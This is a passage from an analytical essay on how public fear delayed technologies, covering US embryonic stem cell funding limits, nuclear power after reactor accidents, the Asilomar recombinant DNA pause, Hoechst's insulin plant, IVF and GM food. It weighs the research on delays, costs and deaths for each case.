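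Vakili and colleagues found that publication trends in states with and without their own funding for human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research were similar until about 2007. Publications then rose steeply in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California eventually produced 30 percent of American hESC papers and Massachusetts 12 percent. Both already had strong universities and biotechnology companies, so they would probably have led without state money, but the timing of the split suggests that the money mattered. Vakili's team cite an estimate that states provided $250 million for hESC research in 2007. The NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008. But much of the approved state money was slow to reach laboratories.

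This kept total output up, but it had drawbacks that a count of papers doesn't show. Scientists spent time raising money and paid for duplicate laboratories and equipment. Scientists at poorer universities, or in states that offered no funding, had fewer ways to continue. State money spent on hESC research was also unavailable for other research or public services. None of these studies puts a money value on the losses.

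Science still gained from work done abroad, some of which might not have happened without the American funding limits. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which researchers and others described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. If the limits encouraged foreign laboratories to expand, part of the gap that Furman and colleagues measured is foreign growth, so the gap overstates what American science lost.

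Even taken at face value, the yearly gaps from 2001 to 2007 add up to less than three years of expected American output. American scientists write about a third of papers on human embryonic stem cells, so the field as a whole lost at most about a year of work, and less if foreign laboratories did some of it instead.

Researchers who depend on a new funder can also lose support later if its priorities change. California's agency, which voters have since enlarged, now funds gene therapy as well. Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*, reports that in September the agency rejected a $12 million trial proposal from two leading medical schools because its priorities had changed, even though its scientific reviewers had scored the proposal 90 out of 100.

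### Whether treatments came later

Treatments have taken far longer than the early enthusiasm suggested. In April 2026 the Charlotte Lozier Institute noted that adult stem cells were still the only stem cells used in treatments approved in the United States. But embryonic cells have now reached phase III trials, the last stage of testing, for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a drug-resistant form of epilepsy, according to the International Society for Stem Cell Research.

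Earlier trials in the first two diseases gave encouraging results. Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells that make insulin. In *Stem Cell–Derived, Fully Differentiated Islets for Type 1 Diabetes* (Reichman et al., 2025), patients received replacement cells grown from stem cells. A year later, 10 of the 12 who got a full dose no longer needed insulin injections, though they have to take drugs that suppress the immune system. People with Parkinson's disease lose the nerve cells that produce dopamine. In *Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (Tabar et al., 2025), 12 people received new ones. The cells survived and caused no serious harm over 18 months, and the patients who received the higher dose moved better. But the trial had no placebo group, and people with Parkinson's often improve on a placebo.

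It is hard to say how much sooner these trials would have happened without the rule. American research held up best in growing the right tissue from stem cells, the main scientific step towards such treatments. The American share of papers on it rose from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 32 percent in 2002–2005, even with few approved lines. If the rule had been the main obstacle, treatments should have reached patients first in countries that allowed the research, such as the United Kingdom, Israel or Singapore. Yet according to ISSCR, nearly half of the world's trials of hESC-based products were taking place in the United States in late 2024. That comparison is imperfect, because companies everywhere want to sell to American patients and foreign laboratories learn from American ones. The rule could plausibly have delayed the trials by anywhere from nothing to two or three years, out of the more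 than 25 years since Thomson's discovery.

### Reprogrammed adult cells

The rule also mattered less once scientists had another source of similar cells. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found how to turn ordinary adult cells back into a state much like that of embryonic stem cells, first with mouse cells in 2006 and then with human cells in 2007. These are called induced pluripotent stem cells. Yamanaka has said that he looked at an embryo, thought how little it differed from his daughters, and decided there must be another way.

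Moral discomfort therefore helped to produce reprogrammed cells, which many opponents accepted as a substitute. The Lozier Institute asks the NIH to move its hESC money to reprogrammed and adult cells. That request fits an objection to destroying embryos, whereas dread of laboratory-grown human tissue would give no reason to prefer reprogrammed cells.

Reprogrammed cells came too late to help when the American gap was widest, and Obama repealed the rule within two years of the human version. Use of reprogrammed cells has grown quickly since then. The Lozier Institute cites a review of clinical trials that found that trials of reprogrammed cells had been expanding since 2019 while hESC trials tapered off. In *Phase I/II trial of iPS-cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson's disease*, Sawamoto and colleagues (2025) implanted nerve cells made from reprogrammed donor cells in seven patients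 in Japan, again without serious harm. ISSCR argues that reprogrammed cells can't replace embryonic ones, because scientists still need embryonic cells as the standard for checking them. That may be a reason to keep some hESC lines available, but it is a weaker reason to keep adding new ones.

### The NIH pause of 2026

On 22 January 2026 the NIH ended its support for research using fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The next day the NIH stopped reviewing new human embryonic stem cell lines for its registry and asked the public whether newer methods could replace the cells (NIH, 2026). Scientists may still use federal money to study the 503 lines already registered, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases.

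The official reasons for the review are practical. Laboratories had been submitting fewer lines, the NIH had approved none since December 2023, and its spending on hESC research had levelled off in 2019 while spending on reprogrammed cells kept rising. But Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has also made moral arguments. He said at his confirmation hearing that the products of science should be ethically acceptable to everybody. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, quotes him calling the use of aborted fetal tissue "morally abhorrent". Moral objections probably influenced the decision to review hESC research, although submissions did fall.

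The public consultation closed on 24 April. ISSCR, which represents nearly 5,000 scientists and others in the field, asked the NIH to lift the pause and warned that restricting access to the cells could disrupt trials just as treatments come within reach. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, also asked for the pause to end (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Summers called for a permanent end to the funding in *NIH Must Permanently End Taxpayer-Funded Destruction of Human Embryos*, a post for a conservative legal group.

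The Lozier Institute went further and argued that even if a line of research is useful, that doesn't settle whether the public should pay for it. It also warned of a public health crisis if companies develop treatments that many patients refuse on moral grounds, as some Americans refused COVID-19 vaccines because of their links to cell lines from abortions. That could happen, but patients who object can decline a treatment without stopping others from having it, and a growing number of the alternative treatments in trials use reprogrammed cells.

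The pause has probably delayed little so far. In 2001 scientists had only a handful of good lines and no substitute, but now they have hundreds of lines and reprogrammed cells. A ban on federal money for the existing lines would do more damage, especially to scientists without support from a rich university or a willing state. The pause lasts while the review goes on, according to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *News & Announcements* page, and the NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since the consultation closed. In October the Department of War banned the use of fetal tissue from elective abortions in research that it conducts or supports, but its order does not cover embryonic stem cell lines.

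## How reactor accidents slowed nuclear power

Unlike the moral objection to embryo research, which changed slowly, fear of nuclear power jumped after specific accidents, so researchers can compare the years before and after each one. On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted, though little radiation escaped. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, spreading fallout across Europe. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

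After Chernobyl, the share of Finns with a favourable view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent (Makarin, Qian and Wang, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, 2024). In Japan, clear opposition rose from 20–30 percent before Fukushima to 70 percent within months (*Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan*, 2026). American support fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, but natural gas also became much cheaper in those years, so Fukushima probably explains only part of the drop.

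Opposition was already strong before any of these accidents. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear plant. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) lists cost, waste and terrorism among opponents' concerns, along with the fear of risks people cannot control. Comparing the years before and after an accident therefore measures only the fear the accident added.

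### How an accident delays a reactor

In a November 1987 referendum, almost 80 percent of Italian voters rejected the laws that supported nuclear power. According to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017), the government then suspended one planned plant and shut another, and the remaining plants closed in the following years.

More often, an accident leads regulators to change the rules while plants are under construction. Makarin and colleagues describe how new requirements force builders to redesign half-built plants and redo finished work. After Three Mile Island, American regulators also required evacuation plans that depended on local governments. On Long Island, county and state officials refused to take part, and the finished Shoreham plant, which cost about $6 billion, closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially.

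Delay is expensive because companies borrow money to build reactors. Suppose a reactor needs $5 billion of labour and materials, and the company borrows at 10 percent a year. If it spends the money evenly over five years, it owes about $6.4 billion when the plant opens. If it spreads the same spending over ten years, it owes about $8.4 billion. If the plant is finished after five years but has to wait another year for its licence, the company owes about $640 million more in interest.

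### How many deaths a missing reactor causes

The harm from slowing nuclear power depends on what generates the electricity instead. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (TWh), roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18 |
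| Gas | 3 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The nuclear figure is 433 deaths from Chernobyl plus 2,314 from Fukushima, most of them due to the evacuation, divided by the 96,876 TWh that reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. Some estimates for Chernobyl are much higher. Using 4,000 deaths, a common projection of the eventual total, raises the rate to about 0.07 deaths per TWh. Nuclear power would be as deadly as gas per TWh if the accidents had killed about 290,000 people.

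The fossil fuel figures come from a 2007 study of European power plants, which Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026) still uses. They are probably too low for the world as a whole, because European plants have strict pollution controls and newer research finds that dirty air does more harm than scientists thought in 2007. Our World in Data suggests the true global rates could be four to nine times higher.

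### The reactors missing after Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues studied the 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear power plant. Their basic equation is:

y(i,t) = β · Post(t) + γ(i) + ε(i,t)

- y(i,t) is the growth in country i's number of working reactors in year t.
- Post(t) is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before it, so β is the change in yearly growth.
- γ(i) and ε(i,t) are the lasting country differences and the unexplained remainder, as in the equation for GM crop yields.

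The average country added an estimated 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident (β = −0.301). The fall was 0.7 a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and close to zero in the other 19, although those 19 also show a fall, smaller than the democracies', after controlling for income. Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors, more than the 363 that existed in 1985.

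They used satellite data on air pollution to estimate the years of life lost. They calculated that a new nuclear plant cleaned the air of the nearest city enough to save about 816,000 years of life, so the 389 plants that were never built would have saved 318 million. They say this preliminary figure "should not be interpreted literally".

That estimate is probably much too high. The regression counts reactors, but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have several reactors. The death rates above also imply a smaller loss. If the shortfall grew steadily to 389 reactors, an average of about 195 were missing over the 38 years. At 7 TWh a year each, they would have produced about 52,000 TWh. If coal had supplied all of that electricity, it would have killed about 1.3 million people at the European rate. Assuming ten lost years per death, that is 13 million years of life, or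 between 50 and 115 million years at the higher death rates that Our World in Data suggests.

The estimate of 389 reactors is also doubtful. The equation has no unaffected group for comparison, so it attributes to Chernobyl the effects of everything else that changed after April 1986, including years of cheap oil and gas. The estimate also assumes that countries would have kept building at the earlier pace for another 38 years. France had 43 reactors in 1985 and soon got most of its electricity from nuclear power, so it had little reason to keep adding more.

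Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil fuel interests used the fear that followed Chernobyl to weaken a competitor. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle, though the estimate is imprecise. After the accident, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, mainly on closely fought bills. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power after the accident, but not more speeches about health or clean air in general.

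This study is stronger evidence that producers exploited public fear than any that exists for GM crops. Its evidence that producers stopped reactors is weaker, because it measures votes, articles and speeches. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, comes closer to showing that they did. It found that longer construction delays in democracies drove the slowdown, which was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

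The slowdown also led democracies to keep old reactors running longer, so by 2020 their reactors were riskier on average than they would have been with steady replacement. Newer designs have an estimated 3 to 60 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years, compared with about 1,000 for the generation of reactors involved in the three famous accidents.

### American orders fell before Three Mile Island

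American reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975. They ordered two in 1978 and then none for about three decades, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered from 1975 on. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to less than half that, so utilities had more plants on order than they needed. Interest rates were also rising, which hurts nuclear power most because construction makes up so much of its cost.

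Three Mile Island therefore didn't cause the collapse in orders, though it delayed reactors already under construction and may have prevented a recovery. Chernobyl also can't have caused most of the 173 missing American reactors that Makarin and colleagues attribute to it. They note that the number of American reactors kept growing after 1979 and stopped growing after 1986. But reactors take a decade or more to build, so the growth came from orders placed before 1975 and would have ended around 1990 even without the accident.

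Safety rules also only partly explain why reactors became expensive. Engineers at MIT reported in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, though some of that supervision was needed to satisfy safety inspectors. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where politicians supported them, were expected to cost $14 billion. The estimate had reached $23 billion by 2017, and the final cost was more than $30 billion. The builders had little recent experience and started before finishing the detailed design.

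*Energy Realpolitik* (2008) attributes long construction times and large overruns to slow, unpredictable licensing, but gives more weight to cheap oil and gas. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) says only a handful of statistical studies have examined how accidents affect reactor construction, and cites one that found economic development to be a significant driver of construction. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (Scientific American, 2016) calls the accident one of several reasons that nuclear power is hard to sell.

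Even so, fear probably affected costs somewhat before 1979. American campaigners fought reactors in court and in hearings throughout the 1970s. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Many environmentalists then preferred coal to nuclear power, so local opposition fits this pattern better than high wages or expensive land, which would have raised the cost of both.

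### Germany's phase-out

Germany's response to Fukushima is the clearest case of fear closing working reactors. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated an exit from nuclear power by 2022, which Angela Merkel's government then postponed into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people protested. The government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, and by May it had returned to the 2022 deadline. The cost of German reactors had not changed, and Germany does not face earthquakes and tsunamis like Japan's.

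Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effects in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data, including electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and plant characteristics, to predict each power plant's output. They then ran it twice for 2011 to 2017, once with the ten reactors that closed in those years and once without them. On data not used in training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent in their yearly output.

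The closures cut nuclear output by 53 TWh a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, extra net imports 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh, and lignite, or brown coal, replaced most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9 percent. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year ($ billion) |
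|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of generating and importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
| Total (before rounding) | 12.2 |

The death toll is plausible. At 24.6 deaths per TWh, the extra hard coal alone would kill about 700 people a year, and lignite is dirtier. The monetary cost of the deaths is less certain. Jarvis and colleagues valued each life at $7.9 million, and using $3 million instead roughly halves the total cost. A second method, based on pollution monitors near power plants, gave a cost of $4.3 billion for the deaths, half the main estimate, partly because it counted only people living within 20 kilometres.

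In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total from $12 billion, a figure many news reports had quoted, to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that this result accounts for faster investment in renewables and holds through 2019.

Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the accidents avoided. Closing the reactors early removed at most about 21 years of accident risk, and €3 billion to €8 billion a year over that time adds up to roughly $70 billion to $190 billion. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is $750 billion, so the closures would pay off only if Germany had otherwise faced a 10 to 25 percent chance of a similar accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident that size every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors,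 which puts its chance at about 1 percent or less over 21 years.

Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, criticised the study as too narrow. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world needs once it gives up fossil fuels. His criticism is fair when the result is used to argue for new reactors, which cost far more than keeping old ones open, but it does not weaken the estimate of what closing reactors that were already built cost.

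Some later estimates are much higher. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the closures, but it assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found that hard coal and lignite replaced about two thirds. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 deaths, which is closer to the yearly rate from Jarvis and colleagues.

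### Japan's shutdown and the price of electricity

Japanese reactors have to stop for regular inspections, and after Fukushima the authorities did not let them restart. Within 14 months the country had no nuclear power. Utilities imported more fossil fuel and raised electricity prices, by about 10 percent in regions that had used little nuclear power and by as much as 38 percent elsewhere.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used those regional differences to estimate how many people died because electricity cost more. Regulators controlled household prices, so prices rose more because of fuel costs than because of changes in demand. Households used less electricity within a month or two of an increase, especially in winter. The researchers then measured whether cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more. They estimated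 at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28 percent of the country's population.

The 2019 version of the study compared its estimate of 1,280 deaths from higher electricity prices with 1,232 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. But 1,280 is slightly below the accident's total of 1,362, so the conclusion depends on extending the estimate, which covered only part of Japan, to the rest of the country. If price rises did as much harm there, the national total would be about 4,600. The 2019 abstract included the comparison, but the abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), leaves it out and reports only that higher prices increased deaths in very cold weather.

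Some of the deaths attributed to higher electricity prices may have been caused by another policy. The government set regional targets for saving electricity and asked people to use less air conditioning. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) compared regions with different targets and linked stricter ones to more deaths in extreme temperatures. Regions that had depended on nuclear power tended to face both higher prices and greater pressure to save, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, but the shutdown was the underlying cause of both.

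Japan had a stronger safety reason than Germany to shut down its reactors. Fukushima had exposed failures in Japanese safety regulation, and other plants stood on coasts that tsunamis could reach, so a pause to check them was reasonable. Keeping most of the reactors closed for a decade is much harder to justify, especially with people dying of cold in the meantime.

### How much of the slowdown fear can explain

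Fear explains nearly all of Germany's early closures and probably most of Italy's. In Japan, even a calmer public would have wanted inspections during the first year or two, but fear explains most of the shutdown after that. According to an analysis reported by State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, antinuclear attitudes were a major factor in both Germany and Japan.

Fear added by the accidents accounts for a much smaller share of the worldwide slowdown after Chernobyl, plausibly a quarter to a half of the estimated shortfall of 389 reactors, or 100 to 200. Excluding the 173 American reactors leaves 216, and some of those would have gone unbuilt anyway because a country already had enough reactors or because gas was cheap. The 100 to 200 range is a judgement, since no study has separated these causes.

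If the gap opened gradually over 38 years, 100 missing reactors would have generated about 13,000 TWh in total. If coal and gas had each replaced half of that, the extra pollution would have killed about 180,000 people at the European death rates, and 200 missing reactors would double that number. The reactors would have killed about 400 to 800 people at nuclear power's historical rate. Newer estimates of the harm from air pollution could make the number of pollution deaths several times higher, but it would be lower if renewables had replaced more of the missing output.

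The Kennan Institute observes that countries nearer Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of the accident. Ukraine, where it happened, still gets more than half of its electricity from reactors. Many of the countries near the plant had few other sources of energy, which suggests that fear matters less when the alternative is dependence on a hostile neighbour.

### The return of support

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that dependence a concern in richer countries. Germany was then buying 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia. South Korea paused its own phase-out, as Deschenes notes, and the United States began paying to keep struggling reactors open.

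Germany kept its last three reactors running a few months past the deadline and closed them in April 2023. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent had supported the phase-out, but in a poll for the broadcaster ARD the month the reactors closed, 59 percent called the closure wrong. The questions differed, but the change is large. Opinion shifted too late to save the plants, which their owners have been dismantling. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the exit a mistake.

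Japan could change course more easily because it had kept many of its closed reactors. In 2023, for the first time since the accident, a newspaper poll found a majority in favour of restarting them. The government's 2025 energy plan dropped the goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of generating about a fifth of electricity from reactors by 2040. But fear has not disappeared. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* cites a survey in which about 40 percent of respondents were neutral towards new plants. They became more supportive when told that the new designs would never require an evacuation, but not when told to assume that Japan had chosen a site for its nuclear waste.

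In the United States, Gallup found 61 percent in favour of nuclear power in 2025, almost back to the level before the Fukushima accident. Congress passed a law in 2024 directing regulators to work faster, and in May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and ordered regulators to decide on new licences within 18 months. Technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres have signed contracts for nuclear power. A deal with Microsoft would reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which ran for decades after the accident at the neighbouring reactor and closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas.

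## Feared technologies that were not slowed for long

All the technologies covered so far faced obstacles for years, and looking only at such cases makes dread seem more powerful than it is. Recombinant DNA and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) also alarmed people in the 1970s, but they reached patients fairly quickly. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, later produced GM crops. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb.

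### The research pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists working on recombinant DNA were the first to raise the alarm about it. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that tumour genes from the monkey virus could get into E. coli, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he did not put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others got E. coli to copy an added gene for antibiotic resistance. On 26 July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking for a pause until experts had assessed the hazards. Scientists everywhere observed the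 pause, although nobody could enforce it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They had little data on those risks, but most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules, which the NIH issued in June 1976.

The rules let scientists do riskier experiments if they accepted tighter containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving at P4. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 required the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened strain, with only about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required feeding tests in animals to confirm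 this.

Public opposition peaked as the rules came out. On the day the NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate on banning the research, which would have stopped it at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015)). No lasting ban followed, and Congress considered several bills to control the work but passed none. The NIH could still enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

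Insulin was the first medicine to come out of this work. Diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cows, and doctors feared a shortage. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the company soon put insulin genes into E. coli. The FDA received the application in May 1982 and approved it in October, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Anniversary of FDA's Landmark Approval of Genetically Engineered Human Insulin*.

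The pause lasted seven months and the rules took another 16, so caution delayed the affected experiments by about two years at most. Berg later suggested that the caution may even have helped the field by calming the public and giving laboratories a common set of rules. That is plausible but hard to test, because scientists everywhere observed the pause, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Berg was also judging his own initiative.

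### Hoechst's insulin plant in Germany

Hoechst, a chemical and drug company based in Frankfurt, also wanted to make insulin with altered E. coli. German companies started from a strong position. In the early 1980s, Germany had more biotechnology patent applications per person than the United States, according to *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009), a study of six German drug companies based on 295 newspaper articles and 18 interviews.

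The Green Party entered the national parliament in 1983 and joined the government of Hesse, Hoechst's home state, in 1985. The Green politician Joschka Fischer led the state's environment ministry, which revoked and blocked the company's permits. A later government restored them. Activists argued that altered bacteria could escape from the plant like radiation from a reactor, a comparison that became much more powerful after Chernobyl in 1986. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reports that officials approved the second stage of the $40 million project, then ordered a delay after several hundred citizens objected.

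In November 1989 a Hesse court stopped construction of a gene technology plant, ruling that companies could not build or run such plants until parliament specifically allowed the technology (Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*). Parliament passed a gene technology law in 1990 and loosened it in 1993. Hoechst received permission for a $66.8 million insulin plant in June 1994, more than two years after applying (The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant*, 1994). The EU authorised Hoechst's gene-made insulin on 21 February 1997 (European Medicines Agency's *Background Information on the Procedure*, 2005). The FDA had approved the American product more than 14 years earlier.

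Opposition probably accounts for five to nine of those years. The lower figure counts from the blocked permits of 1985 to the law of 1990, and the higher one to the permit of 1994. Hoechst's own choices explain some of the rest. It already sold a human insulin made from pig insulin, so it had less need of a new one. In 1988 its board also decided to put future biotechnology investments abroad to avoid slow approvals and bad press.

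German patients lost little from the delay. Dolata (1994) notes in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, a study of the German drug industry, that gene-made insulin appeared 60 times on the country's list of approved medicines by early 1993, counting every dose and form separately. Most of the gene-made medicines on the list came from foreign companies, either directly or under licence to German companies. Hoechst bore most of the cost. An executive told Weber's team that launching a drug a year late cuts its total return by 30 percent, three times as much as overspending the development budget by half.

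Other companies also moved work abroad, but not always because of protests. Bayer began production in Berkeley, California, in 1988, and BASF chose the Boston area for a new research centre. Dolata argues that the big companies mainly wanted American expertise and customers. He points out that BASF kept most of its gene research in Germany and abandoned its first production project there, which already had a permit, because it doubted the drug would work. His explanation seems right for BASF, but Hoechst's board gave delays and bad publicity as its reasons.

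### In vitro fertilisation

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Many people called the process unnatural, and some doctors doubted it could produce a normal child. The general secretary of the American Catholic bishops' conference said that being able to change how conception happens did not give science the moral right to do so. The American government had already stopped funding such research in 1974, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*.

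The public was much less hostile. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) describes a Gallup poll of 2,684 Americans from 4 to 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the first IVF birth. Ninety-three percent had heard of the baby, 60 percent favoured the procedure and 28 percent opposed it. Fifty-three percent said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one. The wording may have raised support for the procedure, since the question gave "not natural" as the reason to oppose IVF and children for infertile couples as the reason to favour it. It is harder to explain the 53 percent who would use IVF themselves by the wording.

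*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001. By 2003, more than a million IVF babies had been born worldwide. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82 percent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent called it wrong.

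IVF is therefore a weak example of a public overcoming its dread. People who defend cloning or the genetic design of babies often say the public will get used to them as it did to IVF. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* argues that the public had no such change of heart about IVF, because its first reaction was "fascination and approval". The 1978 poll supports this. The condemnation came from church leaders and commentators, so anyone who judged public opinion by the headlines would have overestimated the resistance.

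The moral objection has lasted, but it concerns only one part of the procedure, the destruction of surplus embryos. Americans are almost evenly divided on this, with 49 percent calling it morally acceptable and 43 percent disagreeing.

### The same technique in medicine and food

Gene-made medicines and GM crops both rely on recombinant DNA, so comparing public support for them shows what people object to besides the technique. Mohorčich (2018) finds in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* that support is consistently higher for medical biotechnology than for food biotechnology. In an informal survey in Basel, Switzerland, in the winter of 1993, 75 percent of the mostly young respondents approved of gene-made drugs and vaccines, while about 70 percent rejected gene-altered tomatoes and gene-made rennet for cheese.

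Fear of altered genes alone can't explain why genetically modified medicines were slowed less than genetically modified crops. A diabetic benefits directly from insulin, usually through a doctor, while a shopper gains little from soybeans that are cheaper for farmers to weed. The medicines are also made by bacteria in closed tanks, whereas crops grow outdoors, where their pollen can spread.

Hoechst's case helps to separate these explanations, because the plant met fierce opposition even though it was meant to make a medicine in closed tanks. Weber and colleagues found that German consumers did not react negatively to genetically engineered medicines from abroad during the same years. Patients were content with the product, while people living near the plant saw a risk and no special benefit to themselves. Protesters' tactics also accounted for part of the difference. An activist told Weber's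 team that protesters needed a visible target and that companies were easier to picket than "unspectacular university labs".

GM foods with an obvious advantage also did better, at least at first. The Flavr Savr, a GM tomato that stayed firm longer, went on sale in the United States in 1994 with a label explaining the genetic modification. Shoppers bought it, but it failed because its developer, Calgene, had never sold fruit before and could not get its costs down. In 1996, labelled cans of GM tomato paste outsold rival brands, according to Faunalytics' *What Can GMOs Teach Us About Cultured Meat?*.

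European opposition to GM food then rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Mohorčich cites research by the social psychologist George Gaskell that linked the rise to the amount of press coverage, whether or not the coverage was hostile. IVF is a counterexample, since nearly every American had heard of Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, and most approved of the procedure. Publicity may do more harm to a product whose benefits people can't see.

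### Conditions that seem to turn fear into delay

Six conditions recur in these cases and the earlier ones, but they do not prove a rule. They fit cases whose outcomes were already known, and with so few cases, six conditions could explain almost any outcome afterwards. Nobody has a full list of feared technologies, so the share that escaped delay is unknown.

| | Gene-made insulin, US | Hoechst's plant | IVF, US | GM food, EU |
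|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people at risk see a benefit? | Yes | Neighbours do not | Yes | Hardly |
| Is there an easy substitute? | Animal insulin | Imported insulin | Often none | Ordinary food |
| Can one body refuse? | Yes, the FDA | Yes, state officials or a court | Only federal funding | Yes, enough ministers or big retailers |
| Did approval come before opposition organised? | No, but the rules did | No | No approval needed | Only for early crops |
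| Could the work move? | No need | Yes | Yes, to private clinics | Research could, fields could not |
| Was there a triggering accident? | No | Chernobyl | No | BSE |
| Delay | Two years at most | Five to nine years | Little | Decades |

The best-supported explanation is that these technologies visibly benefited the people who bore the risk. Insulin helped patients, including those in Germany, but GM soybeans offered shoppers little visible benefit, and neither did the German insulin plant for its neighbours. Irradiated strawberries, which shoppers could see were fresher, also sold far better than irradiated beef.

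A readily available substitute makes a technology easier to refuse, but it seems to matter mainly when somebody already wants to refuse. Hesse could block Hoechst's insulin plant without depriving any diabetic of insulin, while many infertile couples had no way other than IVF to have a child of their own. American diabetics could also still get animal insulin in 1982, but the FDA approved genetically engineered insulin anyway.

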